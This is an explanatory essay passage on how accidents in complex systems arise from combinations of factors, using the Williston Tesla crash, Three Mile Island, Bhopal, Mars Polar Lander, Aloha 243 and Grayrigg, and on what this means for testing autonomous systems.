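# Why failures in complex systems come from combinations of factors, and what this implies for testing autonomous systems

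## A fatal crash and the terms needed to analyse it

Accident researchers have long held that serious failures in complex systems seldom have a single cause. They usually attribute an accident to several conditions that are each harmless alone and that must all occur, together or in sequence, for the accident to happen. This matters for testing autonomous systems, such as automated cars, robots and software agents, because engineers can test them in only a small share of the conditions they will meet. If failures come from combinations of conditions, testers have to work out which of an enormous number of combinations they have not tried. Much of that work is misdirected if failures usually have a simpler cause, such as one unfamiliar condition or a mistaken requirement.

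Writers on the testing of automated cars often discuss the crash that killed a driver near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Tesla called it the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with its Autopilot system, the radio station WFDD reported. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame.

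At 4:36 p.m., a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane divided road, at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A truck coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes toward a side road. The car struck the right side of the trailer and passed underneath it, which sheared off the car's roof. The car then travelled about 910 feet in total, going through a culvert and two wire fences and hitting a utility pole. The car's driver died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

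The car was running Autopilot, which has one function that holds a set speed and following distance and another that keeps the car in its lane. That makes it a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At this level, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The driver at Williston seems to have paid little attention to the road. The NTSB established from the car's records that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It had shown him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The road dips after a crest, and investigators calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other vehicle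 and respond. Neither the man nor the car braked or steered away. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency brakes were switched on but did not activate.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. Investigators ruled out fatigue, mechanical failure and road design. They found traces of marijuana in the truck driver's blood but could not determine whether it had impaired him.

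### One crash, several counts

A *factor* is a condition that can vary and can affect whether a system fails, such as lighting, speed or a design choice. Published counts of the factors at Williston range from one to four, even without including the drivers.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a paper on testing the neural networks that steer cars, lists one cause, "image contrast", next to a sentence about a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), a set of conference slides, quotes the same sentence but counts two factors. The two sources also differ on a Hyundai that crashed during testing in 2014. *DeepTest* gives the cause as rainfall, while Kuhn counts three factors, namely the shifting angle of the car, the rain and the direction of the sun. Neither source is mistaken. In the truck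 example, contrast is a single quantity that a camera can measure, but it depends on both the truck and the sky.

Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a higher figure. In NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on testing methods, the crash appears as a "very rare four-factor combination": a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The four match a statement by Tesla, which the University of Waterloo has reproduced, but Tesla used them to explain two different things. The white trailer and the bright sky were its reasons why neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the truck. The trailer's height and its position across the road were its reasons why the car went underneath. NIST thus added the conditions for missing a truck to the conditions for what happened on impact. (Other readers have divided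 them differently: Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, counted the trailer's height among the reasons why Autopilot failed to recognise it.)

There is little evidence for the claim about the sky. According to the NTSB, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Low contrast remains possible, since a sky can be bright even with the sun at the viewer's back. Nobody can check this, because the images investigators recovered from the car's camera were unrelated to the crash.

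A simpler explanation is that the car's automation, as the NTSB found, "was not designed to" identify a truck crossing its path. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* describes track tests that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ran on a Model S and a Mercedes as part of its own inquiry. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most of the staged rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA asked had designed its emergency brakes of that period for crossing traffic. On this explanation, the automation would probably also have failed to respond to a dark trailer under a grey sky, and its failure required only one factor, a vehicle crossing the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor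 Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Florida in 2019, when another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the conduct of two drivers and the design of Autopilot. None of the shorter counts includes these factors, because the agency was explaining a death and the researchers were explaining why the truck went undetected. A count of factors means little unless readers know which failure it is meant to explain and how far back the causes were traced. This problem affects accident records generally.

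### Words for the parts of an accident

A *triggering condition* is a factor value, present at the time of operation, without which the failure would not have occurred. The truck's position across the lane was a triggering condition at Williston. Its white paint was one only if the car would have braked for a darker trailer, which the track tests make doubtful. The term *contributing factor* is looser and covers anything that an investigation judges to have helped cause an accident, including design, supervision and management. Autopilot's design is a contributing factor because the NTSB judged it to be one, though another competent investigator might have judged differently.

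A *latent condition* is a weakness that goes unnoticed in a system until other factors make it matter. Autopilot judged a driver's attention by the torque of his hands on the steering wheel, but a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road. Above 45 mph, the software in the crashed car waited between one and five minutes before its first warning. This delay did no harm when the road was clear, so nobody had a reason to investigate it. Tesla shortened the delay in September 2016.

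A *safeguard* is a device, procedure or person meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. The Tesla had a collision warning, emergency brakes, reminders to hold the wheel and a human driver. The warning and the brakes both failed because the system had not detected the truck. A condition that makes several components or safeguards fail together is a *common cause*, and when safeguards share one, counting them can greatly overstate the protection they give. The driver did not depend on the car's sensors, but by then he had stopped paying attention. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, blamed "the combined effects of human error and the lack of sufficient system safeguards", according to ISHN's trade-press report *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash*.

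Sumwalt had in mind a safeguard that would have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The *operational design domain* of an autonomous system is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed, in which its maker says it should work. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. US-27A has intersections and private driveways, but the car's software treated it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed 90 mph there. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, remarked that US-27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had studied the manual could have thought he was following it. The domain also affects testing. Limited-access roads have no crossing traffic, so testers who kept strictly to them would have had no reason to include a truck turning across the car's path.

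Timing also mattered. The witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. If the truck had made the same turn half a minute earlier, there would have been no crash. An *event sequence* is a set of events whose order or timing, as well as their presence, determines whether a failure follows.

### Four ways for a condition to be missing

Programmers write some of an automated car's behaviour by hand, and the car's neural networks learn the rest from examples, especially how to recognise objects in camera images. These examples, usually labelled with the right answers, are called *training data*. A training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights inside the network until its outputs fit the answers, and the weights stay fixed when the network is in use. *Test data* are examples that engineers hold back to check the result. Pei and colleagues describe a common practice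 of splitting one dataset at random to get both. Any condition missing from the whole dataset is then missing from both parts, so the network cannot learn it and the test cannot reveal the gap.

Pei and colleagues also claimed that the conditions at Williston were missing from Tesla's test set. They gave no evidence, and the NTSB published no inventory of Tesla's data. The crash can therefore only illustrate how a condition might be missing from a test set.

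Suppose that every trailer in a dataset appears from behind. A trailer seen from the side is then *a new value of one factor*, the angle of view, and a failure to recognise it needs no combination to explain it. The change in value can be slight. Pei and colleagues darkened a road image a little, and a steering network on Nvidia's DAVE-2 platform, which had correctly chosen to turn left, turned right into the guardrail. (Whether that level of brightness was in fact missing from the training data is another matter, since networks also make errors in familiar conditions.)

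Now suppose that the dataset has plenty of white trailers, plenty of side views and plenty of bright skies, but no white trailer side-on against a bright sky. That is *an unseen combination*: every value occurs in the data, and the set of values never occurs together. A small example from Kuhn makes the definition exact. Take four factors, a, b, c and d, each of which can be 0 or 1, and run four tests:

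| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four tests in the table miss five of the 24 possible pairs of values. Because b and c always have the same value, a system that fails only when b is 0 and c is 1 passes all four tests. A tester who checks the factors one at a time will find no gap, because each factor takes both its values somewhere in the table.

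A dataset can include every combination of conditions and still lack *a new order of events*. A driving dataset might contain many cars coming over crests and many trucks turning left, but in every case the truck clears the road before the car comes into view. A list of the conditions present would look the same for these harmless drives and the fatal one. Still photographs don't record the order of events at all. Kuhn lists one tool for generating tests of combinations of values and a separate one for event sequences.

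*A factor that nobody recorded* is the hardest to find. Tesla gave investigators 53 variables from the car, covering the 42 hours before the crash, but Autopilot had measured torque on the steering wheel, which is a poor proxy for where the driver was looking. The NTSB could conclude that he was inattentive but could not establish why. The same kind of gap in a training or test set can make a check of the data misleading. If nobody has recorded trailer height, a tester could find every combination of the listed factors in the data even though every trailer in the images sits low. Kuhn names "enumerating all conditions that matter" as a goal, and counting combinations cannot replace it.

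Which of these gaps a case falls into depends partly on how engineers describe the data. If they record contrast as a single factor, the white trailer against the bright sky may be a new value. If they record colour and sky separately, the same scene is an unseen combination, and if they record neither, it involves an unrecorded factor. All of these gaps are forms of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The term also covers cases where nothing is missing from the training data but familiar conditions become more or less common.

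The choice of description matters in practice because each problem has a different remedy. A new value calls for data from places and seasons that the collectors have not visited. An unseen combination calls for deliberately mixing the conditions they already have. Gaps in the order of events require tests that unfold over time. If a factor was never recorded, more tests of the recorded ones may achieve nothing. The Williston crash may fit none of these descriptions, since the limits of the automation were a matter of design and Tesla had warned drivers about where to use it. Which of the four accounts for the failures of autonomous systems in use, and how many of those failures come instead from errors in familiar conditions, mistaken requirements or the organisations that build and run the systems?

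## How accident theories explain failure from combinations

Researchers developed the main theories of accidents by studying nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and spacecraft, long before anyone had to explain failures in automated cars. Most of these theories attribute failure to a combination of conditions. They differ on what kind of combination, which affects what a tester should look for.

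### Four failures at Three Mile Island

The best-known theory grew out of an accident in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted. In normal operation, high-pressure water carried heat from the reactor's core to a second water circuit, which made the steam that drove the turbine. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes what went wrong.

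At about 4 a.m., the main pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and the pressure around the core rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it as steam, while control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the first circuit, and that level was high. Fearing that the pressurizer would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure fell. Without enough water, the core overheated.

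Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it, counted four failures. *Book Review*, a course handout on his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), lists them. The pumps on the second circuit stopped. Valves on the backup line were closed because workers had shut them during maintenance two days earlier. The relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light suggested that it had closed. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that three of the four failures had happened before and that any one alone would have been easy to handle. Together they melted over half the core, and he credited a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest.

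Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of these hidden links than an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. *Tight coupling* means the system has little slack, because its steps cannot wait or change order, there is only one way to do the job, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failure even if they cannot stop it. Universities are complex, but they are loosely coupled because they can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. Its complexity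 lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and its tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands them.

Perrow called the result a normal accident or system accident. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents are an inescapable property of the system, even if rare. His theory is discouraging for testers because they can't write tests for interactions that nobody has thought of.

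Perrow also thought that his theory explained only a small share of accidents, and that most were component failure accidents, which people could have prevented. He excluded the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from his theory because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) excluded the Fukushima meltdowns too. He recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but not for the reason he had given. By his own account, it was a failure of management that complexity and coupling had only made worse.

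### Warnings before the accident

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist and one of Perrow's most persistent critics, objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow had already conceded that the theory covers few accidents. Hopkins (2001) raised a more damaging objection in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, where he argued that management failures explain Perrow's main example better than Perrow's technological explanation does.

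Perrow himself published much of the evidence for this view in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), which describes an accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the one at Three Mile Island. A relief valve failed there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water as the pressurizer filled. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor, investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with the same equipment. The memo stayed in the customer services division for months. When a colleague asked about it, the manager responsible gave an offhand answer, roughly that there was no problem.

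A second warning came from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was considering a similar reactor. He described how operators might misread the pressurizer and leave the core without enough water. The NRC had his report in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox had it by April 1978 and replied two months before the accident that it had considered these matters. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, describes the response to Davis-Besse as the most notorious sign of blind spots in the industry's management and regulation.

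Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager at Babcock & Wilcox said he had given the memo low priority because other matters seemed more urgent. Even if the warning had reached the operators, they would have had to remember it among many others and recognise which kind of accident they were in.

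This is a good explanation of how a busy organisation can overlook a warning. It does not show that the interaction was impossible to foresee, because engineers at two organisations had foreseen it. The remedy was also short enough to fit in a memo, which Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent to the other plants after the accident. Perrow's account of the accident also conflicts with his 2012 description of a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". In *Accidents, Normal*, he said that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard. His answer was that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be true, but Three Mile Island cannot prove it. The accident is good evidence that small failures can combine to defeat safeguards and confuse operators, but much weaker evidence that nobody could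 have prevented it.

### Gaps in several safeguards at once

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured a system's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. Each slice stops most hazards but has holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes come from active failures, Reason's term for slips and rule-breaking by operators, which take effect at once. Others come from latent conditions created by designers and managers. Reason argued that most serious accidents involve both.

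The leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 fits this picture well. Perrow puts the death toll at between 4,000 and 10,000. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, a worker washed out some pipes without first inserting a disc to seal them off, and water leaked into a tank of toxic methyl isocyanate. The gauges did not work, and an operator did not open the valve to a relief tank. Three further safeguards, a flare tower, a scrubber and a water curtain, also failed, and the wind carried the gas into a populated area. Leaving out the disc was an active failure, while the broken equipment had probably seemed tolerable as long as nothing leaked.

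Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that each small failure is necessary for a catastrophe but "only the combination is sufficient". Suppose three safeguards stand between a hazard and a patient, and any one of them can stop it. The patient is harmed only if all three fail. Each failure is necessary, because the patient would have been safe without it, but none is sufficient alone, because the other two safeguards would still have held. For this reason Cook rejected the search for a single root cause. This also explains why hospitals and factories tolerate so many faults. Each fault is harmless alone, so managers treat it as minor, and the system runs for years with a changing mixture of them.

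Cook's conclusion depends on a system having many layers of defence. If designers have provided no safeguard against a hazard, one condition can be enough to cause an accident. The automation in the Tesla at Williston had no effective defence against a crossing truck, so the driver was the only defence.

MIT OpenCourseWare criticizes the Swiss cheese model for ignoring common causes and for treating accidents as random events that happen to coincide. Bhopal supports both criticisms. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), attributed the state of the plant to cost cutting and political pressure, which led the company to stop refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduce the workforce. A single policy like this can weaken several safeguards at once, making them far more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would suggest.

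Reason's theory can account for a shared cause, such as a decision to cut maintenance, because that decision counts as a latent condition and the theory doesn't require the holes to be independent. But his Swiss cheese diagram gives engineers no way to show a shared cause, since it draws the defenses as separate slices with scattered holes.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, went further and denied that major accidents usually come from a coincidence of independent failures. In a 1997 passage that Leveson quotes, he wrote that the stage for an accident is prepared "by the normal efforts of many actors in their respective daily work context". Constant pressure to produce more at lower cost leads people to look for quicker and cheaper ways to work. Each change seems reasonable to the person making it, who cannot see how it combines with changes made in other departments. Safety margins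 shrink most, because nobody notices the loss on an ordinary day. The organisation drifts towards the limit of safe operation until a normal variation in someone's behaviour triggers an accident.

Rasmussen argued that without that variation, another would have set off the accident at another time. Leveson says the same of the missing disc at Bhopal, where a similar leak a year earlier had done much less damage. This is compatible with Cook's view that such triggers are necessary. The missing disc was necessary for the accident that day, but the plant could have had an accident sooner or later without it.

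Because drift follows a steady pressure rather than chance, Rasmussen thought that people could predict it and perhaps control it. Drift also means that a successful test describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Guarding against the exact combination of faults behind the last accident doesn't help much either. Cook thought an identical accident extremely unlikely because the mixture of faults keeps changing.

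### Losses in which every part works

Perrow and Cook both defined accidents as combinations of failures. But Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that a system can be lost even if none of its components has failed. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999 as it approached the surface.

The lander slowed down with a parachute and then with descent engines. Sensors on its legs detected the touchdown, and the software was to switch off the engines when it received their signal. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, the sensors also gave false signals earlier in the descent. These would have done no harm if the software had not yet been running, but the engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The program registered a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still above the ground. (Investigators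 could call this only the most probable cause, because the lander sent back no data during its descent.)

The software and the sensors did what their specifications required, so testing each component against its own specification would have found nothing wrong. Leveson located the error in the design of the whole system, including how engineers had divided its functions among the components. The design included the early start, and every descent included the event that produced the false signals, so the combination was not a rare coincidence. A realistic test of the complete sequence might well have exposed the error.

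In another of Leveson's examples, timing mattered more. A computer at an English chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were if any fault occurred. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it followed this rule. By chance, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low flow, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. The same signal a little later might have done no harm, so the accident depended on the sequence of events as well as the combination of conditions.

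The basic unit of Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is the *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must maintain, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. *Controllers*, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators, enforce these constraints. Each controller acts on a process, receives feedback about the results, and relies on a *process model*, its representation of the state of that process. In this theory, an accident happens when the controllers do not enforce a constraint, often because a process model is wrong. For example, the lander's software registered a landing during the descent, and the operators at Three Mile Island wrongly believed that the relief valve was closed and the core covered.

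The same analysis applies to organisations. The rubber O-rings on Challenger did not seal a joint against hot gas, and Leveson asks why NASA chose that design and why reports of damage on earlier flights did not stop the launch. However, STAMP is broad enough to describe almost any past accident as inadequate control, so its success in doing so is weak evidence for the theory. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, is a harder test because it applies the theory before an accident happens.

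Leveson took the term "system accident" from Perrow but uses it differently. Perrow required at least two failures, whereas Leveson means an accident that arises from interactions among components. She classes accidents from component failures separately, even when several failures cascade. Three Mile Island is hard to classify on her terms because the relief valve failed, but the indicator light worked as designed, showing only that the valve had received a signal to close.

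### Whether such accidents can be prevented

Perrow concluded that some complex and tightly coupled systems are so dangerous that society should abandon them, scale them back or redesign them completely. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability researchers credited this success to putting safety first, learning from near misses and keeping backups. They also thought that front-line staff needed the freedom to depart from rules in a crisis.

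Perrow doubted that an organisation could work this way in the systems that worried him. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response has to be immediate and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But unexpected interactions call for local control, because only the people nearest to them can make sense of them. He also cited Scott Sagan's study of near misses with US nuclear weapons, which found high-reliability theory inadequate. However, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that the same near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of sound defences.

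They rejected both positions. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. It therefore cannot show how to run a tightly coupled system safely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, added that La Porte and a colleague had themselves described organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The space shuttle was very different. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems, and it had just over 4,000 critical components in total.

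Leveson and colleagues challenged Perrow's theory using accident rates. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but commercial flying is remarkably safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing, which he rated as less prone to system accidents, include some very dangerous workplaces. Perrow's answer is that he was predicting system accidents rather than all accidents, and he attributed most deaths in mines and factories to component failures. This answer works only if he can classify systems without looking at their accident records. He admitted in a footnote that he may have judged the coupling of some systems partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. They also objected that he rated whole industries, although the designs within an industry can differ greatly.

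Perrow argued that adding safeguards also adds complexity, and his critics agree. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac and colleagues replied that such safeguards are among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen its coupling instead. They can also limit the damage without predicting every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on ships.

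By 2012 Perrow was recommending something similar. He wanted engineers to build systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the others and each could be tested independently. People still dispute how many dangerous systems can be redesigned this way at a price their owners will accept. Perrow thought it impossible for some, such as existing nuclear plants. Leveson's work also shows a limit to his advice on testing, since testing modules separately would not have prevented the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

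### When a well-founded belief is wrong

All these theories treat accidents as the result of some interaction, whether of failures, working components or decisions. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) proposed a rival explanation for some accidents. He called an accident *epistemic* if it happens because engineers hold a belief about the world that is logical and well supported but false. Such an accident can happen without an unusual combination of conditions.

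Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away, exposing passengers in their seats to the open air. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. According to Downer, NTSB investigators found that salt water had seeped between layers of the aluminium skin where the bonding was imperfect. Corrosion forced the layers apart, which put extra stress on the rivets and produced fatigue cracks.

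Engineers already knew that some early 737s were prone to cracks in the skin, but they did not think this was dangerous. They expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and they expected the design to contain the damage if inspections failed. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches across two panels, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. Boeing had also divided the skin into panels ten inches square, with strips called tear straps along the edges. The straps were meant to redirect a crack so that it opened a single flap and let the air out safely, but on Flight 243 the tear continued past them.

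Downer compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents point by point. He considers both unpredictable and unavoidable, but they differ in other ways:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Small failures that interact unexpectedly | A reasonable belief that proves false |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Likely to happen again? | No | Yes |
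| Challenges established engineering knowledge? | Rarely | Yes |
| Gives engineers something to learn from? | No | Yes |

The difference in recurrence matters most for testing. Perrow's four failures might never occur together again, but if engineers are wrong about how metal tears, every aircraft designed on that belief is affected. The mistake can also affect the tests, because engineers who are sure a tear will stop at the next strap have little reason to test what happens if it continues. They could try many combinations of speed, altitude and weather without discovering their mistake.

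The NTSB had a more ordinary explanation of Flight 243. It blamed deficient maintenance at Aloha, which would make the accident a preventable organisational failure, much as Hopkins says of Three Mile Island. The airline protested that it had complied with all the relevant federal requirements and that its practice was not unusual. Downer sides with the airline, partly because few if any sanctions followed, but that is weak evidence. Both explanations may be partly right. Better inspections might have caught the cracks in this aircraft, but they would not have corrected the belief that a tear in any 737 of this design would stop at the next strap.

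## How many factors accident and software records show

The accidents behind these theories became famous partly because they were complicated, so they cannot show whether combinations of conditions are typical. Researchers have therefore counted factors across large numbers of less famous cases. Those who studied accident reports usually found several factors per accident, while those who studied software bug records found that most failures needed only one or two conditions.

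### Loss of control in 126 aircraft accidents

For *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, NASA engineers Belcastro and Foster reviewed 126 accidents from 1979 to 2009 in which an aircraft went out of control or suffered a fault or damage that affected its handling. The accidents killed 6,087 people, and most involved airlines, including small regional ones. Belcastro and Foster read the available reports in full instead of searching for keywords. They sorted the factors they found into 14 types under three headings. *Adverse onboard conditions* are system faults, damage, impairments such as ice on the wings, and inappropriate crew actions. *External hazards* include icing weather, wind shear and poor visibility. *Vehicle upsets* are abnormal movements of the aircraft, such as a stall.

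Belcastro and Foster also put the factors of each accident in order. All 126 accidents had a first factor, 111 had a second, 71 a third, 21 a fourth and one a fifth. By subtraction, 15 accidents had one factor, 40 had two, 50 had three, 20 had four and one had five. On this count, nearly nine in ten accidents had more than one factor.

External hazards began 54 accidents and appeared later in only six. System faults began another 42. Inappropriate crew actions began 18 but more often followed another problem, and upsets usually came second or third. Belcastro and Foster grouped the sequences into ten patterns that covered 109 of the accidents. However, these patterns are very broad. An engineer who knows that external hazards often lead to a problem with the aircraft and then to an upset still doesn't know which hazards to test.

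The count also makes some simple accidents look like combinations. In 14 cases, icing weather put ice on the aircraft or reduced its engine power, and an upset followed. Belcastro and Foster counted three factors in each, but these form one causal chain that began with the weather. Counting upsets as factors is a particular problem because an upset is close to being the accident itself. In 15 of the two-factor accidents, a system fault led straight to an upset, and in nine others an inappropriate crew action did. If an upset is part of the outcome rather than a separate factor, those 24 accidents had one factor each. Together with the 15 accidents originally counted as having one factor, they make up almost a third of the total.

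In other cases the count is probably too low. An Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed off California in January 2000, killing 88 people. In their summary, Belcastro and Foster mention improper maintenance and the failure of a jackscrew assembly, part of the mechanism that adjusts the tail's horizontal stabiliser. But they coded the accident as a system fault alone, because their scheme treats bad maintenance as a source of faults and not as a separate factor. The scheme also has no category for airline management or regulators, so neither could be counted as a factor in any accident.

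How a study defines its sample can also affect the results. Belcastro and Foster found system faults in 45 per cent of their accidents, while an earlier analysis of US airline accidents, which they cite, found failures or malfunctions in about 30 per cent. The samples covered different years, and Belcastro and Foster also chose to include accidents in which controls or engines failed without any upset, which would raise their figure.

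### Three factors or sixty at Grayrigg

A railway accident shows how much such counts can differ even when everyone uses the same evidence. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 other people. It derailed at a set of points, where movable rails direct trains from one track to another. The bars holding these rails in position had failed, and one rail had moved out of place.

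The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded that three factors combined to cause this. A joint between one of the bars and a rail had failed. The gap between the movable rail and the fixed rail beside it was too wide, so passing wheels struck the movable rail and damaged the remaining bars. Five days before the accident, a manager forgot to carry out an inspection that should have revealed the damage.

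Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, applied three methods of analysis to the RAIB's report. The first, a version of Reason's Swiss cheese model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau uses in its investigations, produced a chart with about sixty entries, ranging from nuts that unwound and short winter days to the track owner's approach to risk assessment. The second, Rasmussen's AcciMap, charts decisions and their consequences at each level from government down to equipment. Its chart had only five entries for the actions of individuals, and none for government because the RAIB's report had no information about it. The third, Leveson's STAMP, produced a diagram of who controlled what, with tables of unsafe decisions and the reasons for them, so it gave no comparable number. STAMP requires an analyst to record missing feedback,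 such as the signalling system's inability to detect the failed points. The charts from the other two methods did not show how such feedback influenced managers' decisions.

The methods gave consistent accounts of the derailment but differed in what they recorded and how finely they divided it. Underwood and Waterson rated the ATSB method and STAMP as moderately reliable and AcciMap as low in reliability, so another analyst might well produce a different chart. They did not formally test reliability, and they settled their own disagreements by discussion, so the study may understate how much analysts differ.

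The philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causation helps explain why no count can be final. In 1965 he described a cause as an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. His example was a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit alone could not have burned the house, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough to cause the fire, but the others would not have caused it without the short circuit. The whole set was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned stove could also have started one.

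The forgotten inspection at Grayrigg was an INUS condition of the derailment. So was the arrival of a train, but nobody lists that as a cause because trains normally run there. Investigators choose conditions that were abnormal or that someone could have changed, and they can always go further back, from the inspection to the manager's workload and then to the policy that restricted access to the track. Barnett (2005), writing about shipping, quotes the view that almost any accident can "with equal validity be traced to inadequate design", training or instructions. Every event, even a house fire, has several necessary conditions, so finding several behind an accident doesn't show anything special about complex systems.

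### The missing uneventful flights

Accident records also leave out flights without accidents, so they cannot show on their own whether a factor makes an accident more likely. Belcastro and Foster found snow or icing in 28 of their 126 cases, or 22 per cent. If 22 per cent of all comparable flights also met icing, the figure would give no reason to think icing makes a loss of control more likely. If only 2 per cent did, icing would look very dangerous.

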